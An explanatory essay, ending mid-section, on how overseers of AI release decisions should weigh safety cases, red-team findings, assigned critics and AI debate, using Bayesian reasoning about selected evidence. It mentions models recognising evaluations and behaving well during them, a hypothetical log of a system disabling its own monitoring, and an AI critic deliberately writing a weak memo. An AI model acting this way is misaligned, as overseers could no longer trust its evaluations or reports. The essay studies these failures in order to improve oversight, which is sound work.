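# How overseers should weigh arguments from people and AI systems assigned to argue one side

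## What an assigned role is and what its output tells an overseer

An assigned role is an instruction to argue for or against a conclusion, whatever the speaker believes. Barristers work under such instructions, and so do competitive debaters, whose sides are drawn by lot shortly before they speak. AI developers now give similar roles to staff, outside reviewers and AI models, hoping that an assigned critic will find faults that a friendly reader misses. An advocate is any person or model speaking in an assigned role. The overseer is the person, panel or model that must reach a judgment after hearing the advocates.

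An advocate's statement that a system is dangerous is hard for an overseer to weigh because it doesn't report the advocate's opinion. The statement may still be true, and the advocate may have supported it with the best evidence anyone will ever collect on the question.

### A release decision

Suppose an overseer must decide whether a company may release a new AI system. Before she reads anything, she puts the chance that the system has a serious flaw at 10%. The developer's team then sends her a safety case, a red team sends the results of its attacks on the system, and a critic the company appointed to argue against release sends a memo making that case.

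A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced the form for its nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The team that writes a safety case must argue for safety, and its employer gains if the overseer agrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that assessments of this kind decide whether systems costing billions of dollars reach users. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that the developer writes about its own product. The most likely omission is a problem that nobody on the team looked for. Safety engineers use the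 term "paper safety" when a case only confirms what the team already thought. Feakins and colleagues add that cases for AI systems tend to rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the point of release, whereas aerospace engineers would also cite the design decisions they made during development.

The red team has the opposite brief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as people whose job is to look for a system's weak points and limits and for ways to misuse it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it similarly and mentions "adversarial methods". In the release example, red-teamers earn credit for attacks that work. A list of successful attacks doesn't show how many attempts failed, how often an ordinary user would encounter the same fault, or which attacks nobody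 thought to try. The findings also depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Researchers disagree about how far attack success rates can measure safety, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reviews the dispute.

When a red team reports no problems, the result is also hard to interpret because some models notice that they are being tested. The *Singapore Consensus* recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much test awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

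A critic is a person or model asked to find fault with a proposed answer or safety argument. Some critics are allowed to agree with what they review. The one in the release example must object, so the memo leaves out every reason to release the system. A critic's role also depends on its reward, which can conflict with its instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind training experiment in which one model, "Alice", solved a mathematics problem and another, "Bob", criticised the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the remainder, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. An "Honest Broker" prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, while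 an "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. The reward formula was the same under both prompts, so an honest broker who confirmed a correct solution was arguing for a lower reward. An overseer deciding how much weight to give a critic's agreement should therefore ask how the critic was rewarded as well as what it was told to do.

### Debate and consultancy

AI debate puts two advocates in front of the overseer, called the judge in this field. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for supervising systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends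 on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The models in the original proposal chose their own answers and could choose the same one, but many later experimenters have assigned the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposing statements about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false. In the prompts, the researchers told both copies that winning was "the primary objective", forbade them to concede, and required them to keep to their position even where it conflicted with what they knew.

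In consultancy, the one-sided condition that researchers compare with debate, a single advocate argues for one answer before a judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used it with judges who had to answer hard questions about a science-fiction story they had not read. A consultant who had read the story defended one of two possible answers. The experimenters assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so the judge could infer nothing about an answer from the fact that the consultant was defending it. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think this comparison overstates debate's advantage, because a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse may do so badly. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model chooses which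 answer to defend, as a debater does in open debate.

The scoring in Michael and colleagues' experiment rewarded debaters for persuading the judge. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, less a small penalty for each extra round. A debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's assigned answer. If the judge ended at 80% on the correct answer, the debater defending it scored about −0.32 and the opponent about −2.32. Whether an answer was true affected its debater's score only by influencing the judge, so a debater assigned the wrong answer scored best when the judge was confident it was right.

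### Facts, arguments and conviction

An advocate's output can contain facts the overseer can check, arguments it can judge on their merits, and apparent conviction. One review shows how one of these can be present without the others. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues, reviewing the safety case from outside the company, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter the developer's confirmation bias.

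One step in DeepMind's argument was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. They inferred that severe harm may need only access to a privileged channel and a failure of routine controls. An overseer can check that the outage happened and test the inference without considering who drew it. She might find the inference incomplete, since CrowdStrike's error was an accident and a saboteur might need stealth to get that far. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on who makes it either. But the reviewers' confidence that the safety case falls short should give her almost no further reason to believe it, because they had set out to show that it does.

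Some experimenters write rules that let the judge check part of what each side says. In Michael and colleagues' debates, speakers could quote from the story, and the software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. But the speakers chose what to quote, and together they could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in a round.

### What one piece of evidence is worth

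The likelihood ratio measures how much the overseer should learn from a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that before opening any of the advocates' documents, she has a neutral inspector read one item drawn at random from the system's test records. The item is damning with probability 0.4 if the system has the serious flaw and 0.1 if the system is sound. The likelihood ratio of a damning item is therefore 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

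She multiplies her prior odds by the ratio. A 10% chance of a flaw is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such systems, the 100 flawed ones produce 40 damning items and the 900 sound ones produce 90, so 40 of the 130 damning items come from flawed systems. A harmless item has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, and lowers her estimate to about 7%.

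This calculation works because the inspector drew the item at random. An advocate picks an item that helps their side, so the calculation would need a correction for that selection. Someone also has to supply the 0.4 and the 0.1. Barrett and colleagues reasoned in the same way about DeepMind's test results, asking whether each body of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They reported no numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they described the evidence as moderate confirmation that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for the thinking they had to do, but not for its outputs.

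An assigned advocate's conviction carries little information. An appointed critic will sound certain that the system is dangerous in nearly every case, since that is the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic sounds certain with probability 0.95 if the system is flawed and 0.90 if it is sound. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the overseer should raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 10.5%. Now suppose an engineer on the project, with no instructions either way, would speak up with probability 0.4 if the system were flawed and 0.1 if it were sound. Because she was free to keep quiet, her objection has a ratio of 4, as much as the inspector's damning item, even if she uses the same words as the critic.

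Experiments with AI and human advocates support this. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned language models to sides in policy debates and privately asked each model after every speech to estimate its chance of winning. In 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, both sides' final estimates were above 75%. These estimates measure confidence in winning, not in the motion itself, but when both debaters are that confident, their confidence doesn't help a judge choose between them.

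Sincerity is also a poor test, because people can come to believe the side they are assigned. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at international competitions, where a draw decides who argues for a motion and who argues against it. At the start of each tournament, the two groups held the same beliefs about facts relevant to the motions. After debaters had learned their side and prepared for 15 minutes, but before anyone had spoken, the groups' beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that helped its case. The debaters could win money for accurate answers, so their answers probably reflected what they believed.

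Professionals' judgments also drift toward the side they think they are working for. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by the same offenders, and misled them about which side had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations.

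Still, an advocate's arguments can carry some trace of what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, established what four models thought about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them argue both for and against their own views. The models were more persuasive on the side they agreed with. But another model, comparing individual arguments, rated those written against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge trying to infer belief would have to know which of these signs to look for.

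### Two opposite errors

The first mistake is to treat advocacy as belief. In the release example, the overseer might reason that the developer's team thinks the system is safe while the red team and the critic think it is dangerous, so opinion runs two to one against release. But the company set that count when it assigned the roles, before anyone had examined the system, and a second critic would have made it three to one. AI judges can make a similar mistake. In some of the model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking the critic's claim.

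The opposite error is to dismiss a good argument because its author was told to make it. The critic's assignment explains why the memo exists but has no bearing on whether the memo is right. If the critic has attached a log showing the system switching off its own monitoring, the overseer can check the log herself. An overseer can make both errors with one document if she lets the memo's tone alarm her and then skips the appendix because an assigned critic compiled it.

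An overseer can easily separate an argument from the advocate's conviction when she can follow the argument. But debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, and she may take little from a fluent technical argument she cannot follow except the advocate's confidence. She has four broad ways of dealing with this, each with its defenders. She can give opposed advocates strong incentives to expose each other's mistakes, then accept the winning side's position. She can discount each side for its role, by asking what an advocate with the same instructions would have shown her if the system were sound and what it would have shown her if the system were flawed. She can set the roles aside, ask everyone involved what they sincerely believe, and pool their answers by combining their probability estimates into one with a fixed rule. Or she can ignore who raised each objection and turn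 it into a specific reason for doubt, which safety engineers call a defeater, that somebody must check before the system is deployed.

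## The case for letting opposed advocates contest the question

An overseer who decides a question by having opposed advocates contest it doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Supporters of this approach argue that it doesn't depend on the advocates being honest, because an error that helps one side hurts the other, so the side it hurts always has a reason to expose it.

### The advocate in court

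James Boswell, a lawyer, once asked Samuel Johnson what he thought of supporting a cause one knows to be bad. Johnson replied, in Boswell's *Life of Samuel Johnson* (1791), that a lawyer does not know a cause to be "bad or good till the judge determines it". A lawyer who thinks his cause is bad is relying only on his own reasoning. An argument that fails to convince him may still convince the judge, and the judge may be right. In a 1773 conversation recorded in Boswell's *Journal of a Tour to the Hebrides* (1786), Johnson added that a lawyer must not lie or produce a deed he knows to be false, and must give his client an honest opinion if asked. But a lawyer who decided for himself what the evidence proved would "usurp the province of the jury and of the judge".

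American lawyers still work under this division of labour. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers at trial from telling the court whether they personally think their side deserves to win, a witness is believable or the accused is guilty (reprinted in a training course by ACC (2022), an association of in-house lawyers). The rule excludes statements that should barely move a careful listener but might sway a jury. Judges also routinely tell jurors that the lawyers' closing arguments are not evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers tells its members not to refuse a criminal defence merely because they think the accused is guilty.

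However, courts don't rely on the contest alone. The Nebraska Judicial Branch explains in a comment on its candour rule that a lawyer need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law" but must disclose a directly adverse legal authority that the other side has missed. An overseer could likewise require a developer's team to disclose unfavourable test results that no critic would think to ask for.

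A contest can also leave the judge evenly divided. Courts handle this by giving one side the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the plaintiff loses if the judge thinks it is exactly 50% likely. An overseer needs a similar rule before she reads the documents. If the developer has the burden of proof, and the safety case and the critic's memo leave her evenly divided, the system is not released.

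### Paying for the search

All this assumes that each side already has its evidence, but finding evidence takes time and money. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans will do this work for less than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model compactly, and invented numbers make it easier to follow.

Suppose a company has released an AI system to a small group of users. The overseer can extend the release to everyone, withdraw the system, or leave things as they are. There may be strong evidence for extending the release and, independently, strong evidence for withdrawing the system. If she has evidence for only one change, she makes it, but if she has evidence for both or neither, she leaves things as they are.

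Searching for either kind of evidence costs an investigator £3,000 of effort and succeeds a quarter of the time. The overseer can't check how hard anyone worked. She can recognise good evidence, but she can't write an enforceable contract that pays for it, so she ties bonuses to her decision, which everyone can see.

If the overseer hires two opposing advocates, the one who argues for wider release earns a bonus only when she extends the release. She does so only if his search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A bonus of £16,000 is therefore worth £3,000 to him on average, just enough to cover his effort. His opponent has the same odds and bonus, so the overseer pays an average of £6,000 for both searches.

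Now suppose the overseer instead hires one neutral investigator and offers him £16,000 if she makes either change. If he searches on one side only, he earns £4,000 on average and spends £3,000. If he searches on both, exactly one search succeeds with probability 0.375, so he earns £6,000 on average and spends £6,000. He therefore does better by searching only one side. A second discovery can cancel the first, so an investigator who finds evidence for both changes earns no more than one who finds nothing. To get him to search both sides, the overseer must raise the bonus to £24,000, and she then pays £9,000 on average for work that partisans do for £6,000. In general, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, a partisan needs a bonus of K / (x(1 − x)), while the neutral investigator needs K / (x(1 − 2x)) to search both sides. Once x reaches one half, no bonus is large enough for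 him to do so.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Investigators can't forge or hide evidence, and a search for evidence on one side never turns up evidence for the other. A real red team looking for faults may also learn how well the system works, and not report it. The model also assumes that nobody can pay directly for evidence, but this matters less, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

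Timing also matters, because critics often start work only after the developer has finished its case. Beniers and colleagues let two advocates search for evidence over two periods. Once one finds evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo. The overseer must then pay for that outcome as well, and advocates sometimes get paid for doing nothing. She can avoid this by having them search in turn and basing the second advocate's bonus on what the first found. With the numbers above, a critic would need £12,000 for restoring the status quo after a developer's successful search. However, searching in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

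*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested whether partisans search harder for evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down. The students bought facts with points, at a rising price, and believed that unspent points would increase their pay. Half the students each represented one of the two men and stood to earn more if he won. The rest had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and earned the same whatever the verdict. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

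Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the evidence ran against them, about 26 compared with 20. The neutral students' behaviour fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's argument. Nobody paid them for a verdict and every fact cost them points, so a purely self-interested investigator in their place would have bought nothing.

Partisans in the experiment also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. When a quarter of the facts favoured one man, about 36% of the evidence the judge received from a pair of opposed partisans favoured him, because the attorney with the weaker case had searched harder. With neutral pairs, the share stayed at 25%. Partisan search therefore made a lopsided case look less lopsided. Lind and colleagues partly defend this effect. Extra digging by the losing side helps to correct the error if the facts found early on happen to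 be unrepresentative, but otherwise it makes the stronger case look weaker than it is.

A partisan facing a neutral attorney skewed the evidence more. When the facts were evenly balanced, 60% of those the judge heard favoured the partisan, and when 75% of the facts favoured the partisan, the judge heard 88% in the partisan's favour. An overseer who reads a developer's safety case alongside a neutral reviewer's report is in a similar position to the judge, which is a reason to appoint a critic who must object.

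### Silence, expense and exaggeration

An overseer who could investigate for herself might still make better decisions by hearing two partisans. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who relies on her own investigation with one who hears two interested parties. Hearing the parties produces strictly better decisions, even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information helps the arbitrator more than the last, while improvements in her own information don't have this growing benefit. This is partly because a party's failure to present evidence is more informative when the party is better informed. If a developer would find a reassuring test result nine times in ten when one exists, its failure to produce one suggests that there is none.

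Models of this kind usually assume that parties can report for free. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2016) make each report costly and find that rivals then typically fail to reveal everything. A party reports only if doing so will shift the decision by more than the report costs, so both stay silent when the truth is close to what the adjudicator would decide anyway. If these middling cases are the most common, she can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one party. The other then bears the burden of proof, and she treats its silence as a sign that the facts are against it. That party stays silent in extreme cases, which are rarer, and reports in the middling ones.

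The economist Gordon Tullock objected to adversarial proceedings as wasteful. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, report that such critics complain that the parties duplicate each other's work and spend too much on misleading the court. Emons and Fluet accept that advocates distort the truth, but ask whether the distortion misleads anyone. In their model, the plaintiff and defendant both know the true damages, while the arbiter knows only what such cases are usually worth. Testifying has a fixed cost plus a cost that grows with the square of the distortion, because experts charge more to stray further from the truth.

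In equilibrium, the plaintiff and defendant never both testify. If the true damages are close to the average, neither testifies, and the arbiter awards the average. If they are well above it, the plaintiff testifies and exaggerates, and the arbiter expects this and subtracts the right amount. Suppose the average is 10 and the fixed cost of testifying is 1, in the model's units. A plaintiff who claims 13 then receives the true damages, about 12.1, and has wasted money on exaggeration without deceiving the arbiter.

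The alternative to an adversarial procedure is an inquisitorial one, in which an arbiter decides in advance how many parties must testify. Emons and Fluet find that the inquisitorial procedure works better when mistakes matter very little or a great deal. Between those extremes, the adversarial procedure can work better because the parties spend money only on cases that are far from average.

The reply to Tullock may not apply to AI advocates. The arbiter can correct for exaggeration only because bigger lies cost more and she knows how much more. A language model can write a very misleading memo for about the same cost as an accurate one, so she can't reliably tell how much to discount it.

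### Cross-examination

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote this claim and a critic's reply that it is an article of faith, then build a model in which cross-examination can make verdicts worse.

A plaintiff, who carries the burden of proof, and a defendant each choose how hard to search for evidence. Half of the time, the only evidence is one suggestive item, which points the right way in 70% of cases. In the other half, there is also a decisive item. A plaintiff who finds both can submit a favourable suggestive item and hide a decisive one that goes against him. Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether he is hiding something. Redirect examination, in which his own lawyer questions him afterwards,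 gives him a chance to clear himself. The results for one type of questioning are below.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Plaintiff hiding evidence fails questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
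| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail her questioning as often as possible, whether or not he is honest. She therefore chooses questions so that a failure lowers the arbitrator's confidence in the plaintiff's case to exactly 50%, where the burden of proof means the defendant wins. A ruling at that point is as likely to be wrong as right, so if both sides searched as hard for evidence as before, questioning would only replace some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with wrongful wins for the defendant. But both sides search less, because the plaintiff expects to win less often and the defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding her own.

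Redirect examination protects most of the honest plaintiffs, but it also lets more dishonest ones through. Even with redirect, decisions can still be less accurate than they would be with no questioning. With a different type of test that catches more concealment but also makes more honest plaintiffs look guilty, decisions were correct 76.8% of the time with no questioning, 71.7% with cross-examination alone, and 76.0% with cross-examination and redirect. An arbitrator with direct access to the evidence would have been right 85% of the time.

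Fluet and Lanzi also show that cross-examination followed by redirect reveals the same information as neutral questioning by an adjudicator who can ask the same questions. In the release example, the overseer should let the developer's team answer the critic's memo before she rules, or ask the follow-up questions herself.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving and colleagues applied the case for opposed advocates to AI systems whose work a human can't check directly. The two AI debaters pick their own answers, so neither is forced to lie. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas human competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered.

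Suppose two debaters are advising a traveller on where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single chain of objections until one debater has no answer, without seeing a full comparison of destinations. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. If both debaters choose the strongest objections they can find, an answer that survives this chain would probably have survived other chains too.

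The paper includes a theorem about how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can settle. In the theorem, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer only questions that are quick to compute. If one advocate supplies a proof, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, a class called NP. Each further round of argument and reply widens the range. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

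Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many lie below 500 and how many above. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half where she is wrong and makes her divide it again. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice cannot defend the false total, even though the judge only does some addition and tests one number.

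The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge checks without error. It also allows the designer to choose a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and think the quality of human judges should be tested by experiment. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) also criticises them for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it.

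Later theorists have dropped the assumption of unlimited computing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that when a question has a suitable debate protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even when its computing time is limited. Many questions have no known protocol of this kind, and an honest debater may then be unable to find the flaw in a long, tangled argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

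Irving and colleagues also had doubts about the judge. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already hold, so a debater might win with a falsehood that the judge believed from the start. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a single chain of objections may miss their combined weight. They proposed that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces add up, but they were unsure about harder cases. A debater who expects to lose also has reason to gamble on a misleading argument, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Scoring debates on a scale, instead of as a win or a loss, would discourage that.

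The only full experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single inked pixels to the classifier, which saw nothing else. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose them, it sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its false digit in advance and won if the classifier picked any wrong digit. An overseer can apply this result by having each advocate commit to a specific claim before the argument begins.

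Neither program could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the classifier only by choosing which true pixels to show. It was most successful at passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because the rules allowed the honest program to reveal only inked pixels. Otherwise, it could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

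## The case for discounting what each side shows

The dishonest program in the handwritten-digit experiment misled the classifier using only real pixels. Selected evidence is evidence that someone shows because it favours one side. Supporters of discounting treat everything an advocate shows as selected evidence, even if every item is genuine. They want the overseer to ask how likely this advocate would be to produce this output if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The resulting likelihood ratio can differ greatly from the ratio for the item alone.

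In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) shows that the same true report can support different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands tails two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. A speaker might also have decided to mention those three flips only if all ten together made a heads-biased coin more than 98% likely. That takes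 at least eight heads, so the odds would be at least 64 to 1.

### The worst of ten items

In the release example, the overseer initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 10%, and one damning item from a neutral inspector raised it to 31%. Suppose the damning item comes instead from the appointed critic, who has read ten items from the test records and attached only the worst. As before, each item is damning with probability 0.4 if the system is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound, and for now the items are independent.

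The critic can attach a damning item whenever the ten include at least one. If the system is flawed, all ten are harmless with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the critic succeeds with probability 0.994. If the system is sound, all ten are harmless with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the critic succeeds with probability 0.651. The likelihood ratio is 0.994 / 0.651, or about 1.5, compared with 4 for the inspector's item. The overseer's odds that the system is flawed rise from 1:9 to about 1.5:9, a probability of 14.5%. Among 1,000 such systems, the critic would find a damning item in about 99 of the 100 flawed ones and 586 of the 900 sound ones.

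If the same critic reports nothing damning, the overseer learns far more. This happens with probability 0.349 if the system is sound and 0.006 if it is flawed, so it favours soundness by about 58 to 1. Her estimate of the probability that the system is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.2%. A harmless item from the inspector would have lowered it only to 7%.

She can also make the critic disclose all ten results. Each damning result then multiplies her odds by 4 and each harmless one by two thirds. If three are damning, her odds are multiplied by 4³ × (2/3)⁷, or about 3.7, and her estimate rises to 29%. If only two are damning, the multiplier is about 0.62 and her estimate falls to 6.5%. A critic who attached only those two logs would be arguing against release when all ten results together favour it.

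The developer's team might answer the memo with the most reassuring of the same ten items. This adds almost no evidence, because ten items will nearly always include a harmless one whether or not the system is flawed.

Selection matters much less when a sound system would hardly ever produce the exhibit. Suppose the critic's worst item is a log of the system switching off its own monitoring, and that any one item shows this with probability 0.02 if the system is flawed and 0.0005 if it is sound. If the log were drawn at random, its likelihood ratio would be 40. As the worst of ten items, it still has a ratio of about 37, which raises the overseer's probability that the system is flawed from 10% to 80%. An overseer who discounted every exhibit from a critic by the same fraction would give this log far too little weight.

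### Weak and lazy critics

The calculations behind 1.5 and 58 assume ten independent items and a critic who read each one properly. The table shows what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

| Who searched, and how | Ratio of a damning item | Chance of a flaw after it | Silence favours soundness by | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector, one random item | 4 | 31% | 1.5 to 1 | 6.9% |
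| Critic, ten independent items | 1.5 | 14.5% | 58 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Critic, ten items from two test runs, identical within each run | 3.4 | 27% | 2.3 to 1 | 4.7% |
| Critic who recognises half of the damning items | 2.2 | 20% | 5.6 to 1 | 2.0% |
| Critic who reads only three items | 2.9 | 24% | 3.4 to 1 | 3.2% |
| Critic with a 10% chance of never having opened the file | 1.5 | 14.5% | 3.9 to 1 | 2.8% |

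When the items are copies of each other, the critic has fewer independent chances to find something damning. A damning item is then stronger evidence, and the critic's silence is weaker evidence. If all ten items came from one run, the critic would have no advantage over the inspector. The overseer also has to check for duplicates under full disclosure, because three logs of a single crash should count as one factor of 4, not three.

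A critic who often fails to recognise a damning item changes both figures, as does one who stops after three items. By contrast, a 10% chance that the critic never opened the file lowers the probability of a damning exhibit by a tenth whether the system is flawed or sound, so the ratio for an exhibit stays the same. But silence loses nearly all its value as evidence that the system is sound, because an idle critic is also silent about flawed systems. Even a 1% chance of idleness lowers the ratio for silence from 58:1 to about 22:1.

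This makes the reassuring half of the calculation fragile. An overseer who wants to rely on a critic's silence needs some evidence that the critic would have reported a fault. She could get it by planting known faults in the records and counting how many the critic reports. She should also consider whether the critic wants to succeed. Kingreaper, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, points out that someone who argues feebly for one box may be paid by the other box's owner. Similarly, an AI critic that would rather see the system released could deliberately write a weak memo.

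### Reading a red team's findings

A red team's output raises the same problem with larger numbers. If the team reports a failure and someone else reproduces it, the overseer can be sure that the system can fail that way, but she can't tell how often it does. Suppose the team made 10,000 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 produces the failure, the team was virtually certain to see it at least once. If one in 10,000 does, the team still had a 63% chance. Knowing only that the team found the failure therefore favors the higher rate by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence for telling apart two rates that differ tenfold. Knowing how many attempts produced the failure would help much more, since she should expect about ten in the first case and one in the second.

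If a single failure would be catastrophic and an attacker could cause it on purpose, the overseer needs to know only that it can happen, not how often it does.

How strongly a report of "nothing found" suggests that a model is sound depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and the team searching for one would find it 80% of the time and never reports a flaw that isn't there. The team is then five times as likely to find nothing if the model is sound as if it is flawed, so a report of nothing found lowers her estimate to 2.2%. But if a flawed model has an even chance of recognising the exercise as a test and behaving well throughout, the team would find the flaw only 40% of the time, and the same report lowers her estimate only to about 6%.

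The size of the search matters too. After 300 independent attempts with no failure, she can largely rule out a failure rate of 1%, because at that rate 300 attempts would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would produce none 99.7% of the time. In a product with a million sessions a day, that lower rate means about ten failures a day, provided ordinary sessions resemble the team's attempts.

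When a critic objects to every system, the overseer learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, but she can still learn from how good the best objection is. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's estimate should change as a clever arguer speaks. It should rise with each point, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to offer, and drop sharply when he reaches "Therefore", because he has no more points to make. An overseer can read a critic's memo the same way. If a capable critic with full access to the test records opens with complaints about the formatting of the safety case, she can treat the memo almost as if the critic had raised no objection.

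### Why a developer's silence is a bad sign

A critic's silence is reassuring because the critic wanted to find faults, but a developer's silence about a test it has run suggests that the result was unfavorable. The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out how far this second inference goes. In his "persuasion game", a salesman has several pieces of data about a product's quality. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and decides how much to buy.

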